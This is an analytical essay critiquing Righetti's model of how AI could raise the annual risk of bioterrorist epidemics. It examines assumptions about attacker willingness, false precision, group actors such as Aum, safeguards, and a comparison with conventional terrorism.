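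Righetti tested this by changing one factor at a time for science graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising their willingness to 1 per million took it to as much as 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000, because many more people would be able to attack and each would be more likely to try.

Willingness also affects how much difference AI seems to make. With the rounded values, AI multiplies the risk by eight. If PhDs were ten times as willing as Righetti assumes, AI would multiply the risk by only about three, because people who don't need AI would already be causing most of it. If they were a tenth as willing, AI would multiply the risk by about 18. The estimate of the increase is still a little more robust than the estimate of risk before AI, since across this range the increase varies by a factor of six and the risk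 before AI by a factor of 19.

Nearly half of the predicted increase comes from the assumption that AI makes people twice as willing to try. Without that assumption, the estimate would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Three reviewers questioned such an adjustment or declined to make it. Even a perfect laboratory uplift trial could not test the assumption, because its participants don't want to attack anybody.

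### Is the precision false?

A lower limit of "146" deaths a year is too precise, given how little anyone knows about the inputs. The text of Righetti's report puts practical success for graduates at 50%, but the figure is 33% in the summary and 26% in the detailed tables. Using 50% for graduates and everyone else would put the risk with AI at about 2.0% instead of 1.4%. Both figures in the claim that AI raises the risk "from 0.15% to 1.0%" are far less certain than they look when quoted alone.

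Past attempts at such estimates give further reason for doubt. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. They could still disagree because each chose his own inputs.

He replies that decisions about AI will rest on some estimate anyway, and that using numbers exposes assumptions that words conceal. This is a good reply, though a limited one. Two people who both call an attack "unlikely" may mean 10% and 0.01%, and a formula lets them find out which factor they disagree about. Readers could notice the three different values for practical success only because he published his inputs. Google DeepMind similarly calls its own CBRN estimates "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data, but still uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritize.

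The estimate is more reliable for comparing options than as a forecast. The historical record barely tests it, because 31 years without such an epidemic would be likely under any pre-AI rate in his 90% range. Governments with access to police and intelligence files could test it better by comparing the number of serious attempts they find with the number the model implies. If they found hardly any over several years, the estimate of willingness would have to fall, and the estimated risk would fall with it.

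### When the supply of attackers changes

The model uses one average rate of willingness, but violence clusters in time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. He adds that heavy news coverage of a new virus could inspire several attempts at once. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

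A wide range around the average allows for the possibility that the rate is generally higher or lower than expected, but it doesn't show when the danger is concentrated. An average of 1% a year could mean 1% every year, or 0.1% in nine years and 9.1% in the tenth, and the model cannot represent the difference. The second pattern calls for warning systems and spare capacity that a government could switch on quickly.

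It also doesn't include the response to a first attack. Success might attract imitators, but it would also bring arrests, new laws and much closer scrutiny of anyone buying laboratory equipment. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

### Groups like Aum

Righetti's definitions exclude Aum. They also exclude anthrax, which Aum tried, because it does not spread from person to person. He accepts that a large anthrax attack could kill as many people as some pandemics, but he thinks individuals could not carry one out. He therefore describes his figures as closer to a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI than to an estimate of it.

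He makes this omission partly for simplicity and partly because AI adds less to what skilled groups can do if they can already succeed. One assessment he cites gives "somewhat capable" groups a 40% to 50% chance of success without advanced AI, compared with at most 5% for novices.

Aum's record is weak evidence against that argument. Aum had the budget of a somewhat capable group and pursued biological weapons on and off for several years, but harmed nobody with them. A single failure is unsurprising if the chance of success is 40% to 50%, so the case can't refute the assessment. But if well-funded, educated groups fail more often than specialists think, they too have a lot to gain from better advice.

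How much the omission matters depends on how many such groups there are. One comparable group every 30 years with a 20% chance of success would add a risk of about 0.7% a year, more than four times the median estimate for lone actors before AI. These inputs are only illustrative, but they are reasonable, so a focus on individuals could miss most of the present risk.

### Defences that also improve

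The 1.0% estimate assumes that AI becomes much more useful to attackers and nobody responds. Righetti chose this scenario to show how much safeguards would help, so the estimate is not a prediction.

Using the rounded values again, suppose that safeguards deny AI help to 90% of would-be attackers. The risk falls from 1.4% to about 0.3%:

0.17% + 0.1 × (1.38% − 0.17%) ≈ 0.29%

If instead the safeguards covered only half of them, because the others used unprotected models, the risk would be about 0.8%. The result therefore depends on the least protected capable model people can get, and no single company controls that.

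To bring 1.4% back to 0.17% with only defences outside AI, the police and controls on materials would have to stop about seven in eight of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. That is a lot to expect, although better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would reduce deaths even if attacks still occurred. AI may also help researchers develop these defences. The model can represent such improvements through its factors for practical success, spread and deaths, but the main scenario leaves all three unchanged.

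### Should conventional attacks count as much?

Developers' thresholds don't cover conventional bombings like the one McVeigh and Nichols carried out. Google DeepMind lists three domains of misuse: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the same three, along with loss of control over AI. A model could become far better at helping bombers without reaching any of these CBRN thresholds. Companies may still refuse such requests under their ordinary rules, but those rules don't come with the same testing or promise to delay a release.

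Ryan Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that the labs should give conventional threats similar importance. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed more people than any non-state chemical attack on the public. (He gives the toll of the Tokyo attack as 19, but the highest official figure is 14, which makes his comparison slightly stronger.) He wants labs to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to weigh how likely a threat is as well as how bad it would be. He also wants stricter limits on help with military manuals, and more cooperation with police to identify accounts used for illegal purposes.

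The main argument for prioritizing CBRN weapons is severity. Righetti calculates that if an average epidemic kills 300,000 people, raising the annual chance of one by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. That is about as many deaths as nearly nine more Oklahoma City bombings every year would cause.

Rough arithmetic shows how close the two sides might be. If AI made conventional attacks 10% deadlier, it would add about 560 deaths a year to the 2025 toll of 5,582. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000, which is 21 times as many, but it assumes that AI crosses both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. The table shows the result if the chance of that is one in ten.

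| Estimate | Extra deaths a year if the scenario happens | Multiplied by a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| All reviewers, combined medians | 6,000 | 600 |
| Specialist reviewers only | 2,000 | 200 |
| Conventional attacks, 10% deadlier | | 560 |

On these figures, Brobst's request to treat the two threats as similarly important is reasonable. But the estimates for epidemics are medians, and averages might be about four times as high, which would put epidemics ahead in all three rows. The 10% for conventional attacks is an assumption. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, and the figures don't justify much confidence that either threat deserves ten times the attention of the other.

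A company also has to consider how much harm its safeguards would prevent. Instructions for conventional weapons are easier to find elsewhere, so an attacker who is refused may just use a search engine. Brobst answers that people are more likely to use information when it is easy to get, and Boko Haram's use of chatbots partly supports this. But engineers, soldiers and aid workers routinely translate technical manuals, and a strict filter would block many of them. His proposal to look for suspicious accounts even when nobody has broken the terms of service would also expose many innocent people to the police.

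The severity argument also doesn't cover the whole CBRN category. It is strongest for contagious diseases, because an outbreak can keep growing after the attack, which a chemical release can't do. Aum's two sarin attacks killed about an eighth as many people as the Oklahoma City bombing, so by death toll alone, nerve agents belong in the same category as truck bombs. The main reason to treat nerve agents more strictly is that the Tokyo attack was hurried, so its death toll is a poor guide to the most harm a chemical weapon could do.
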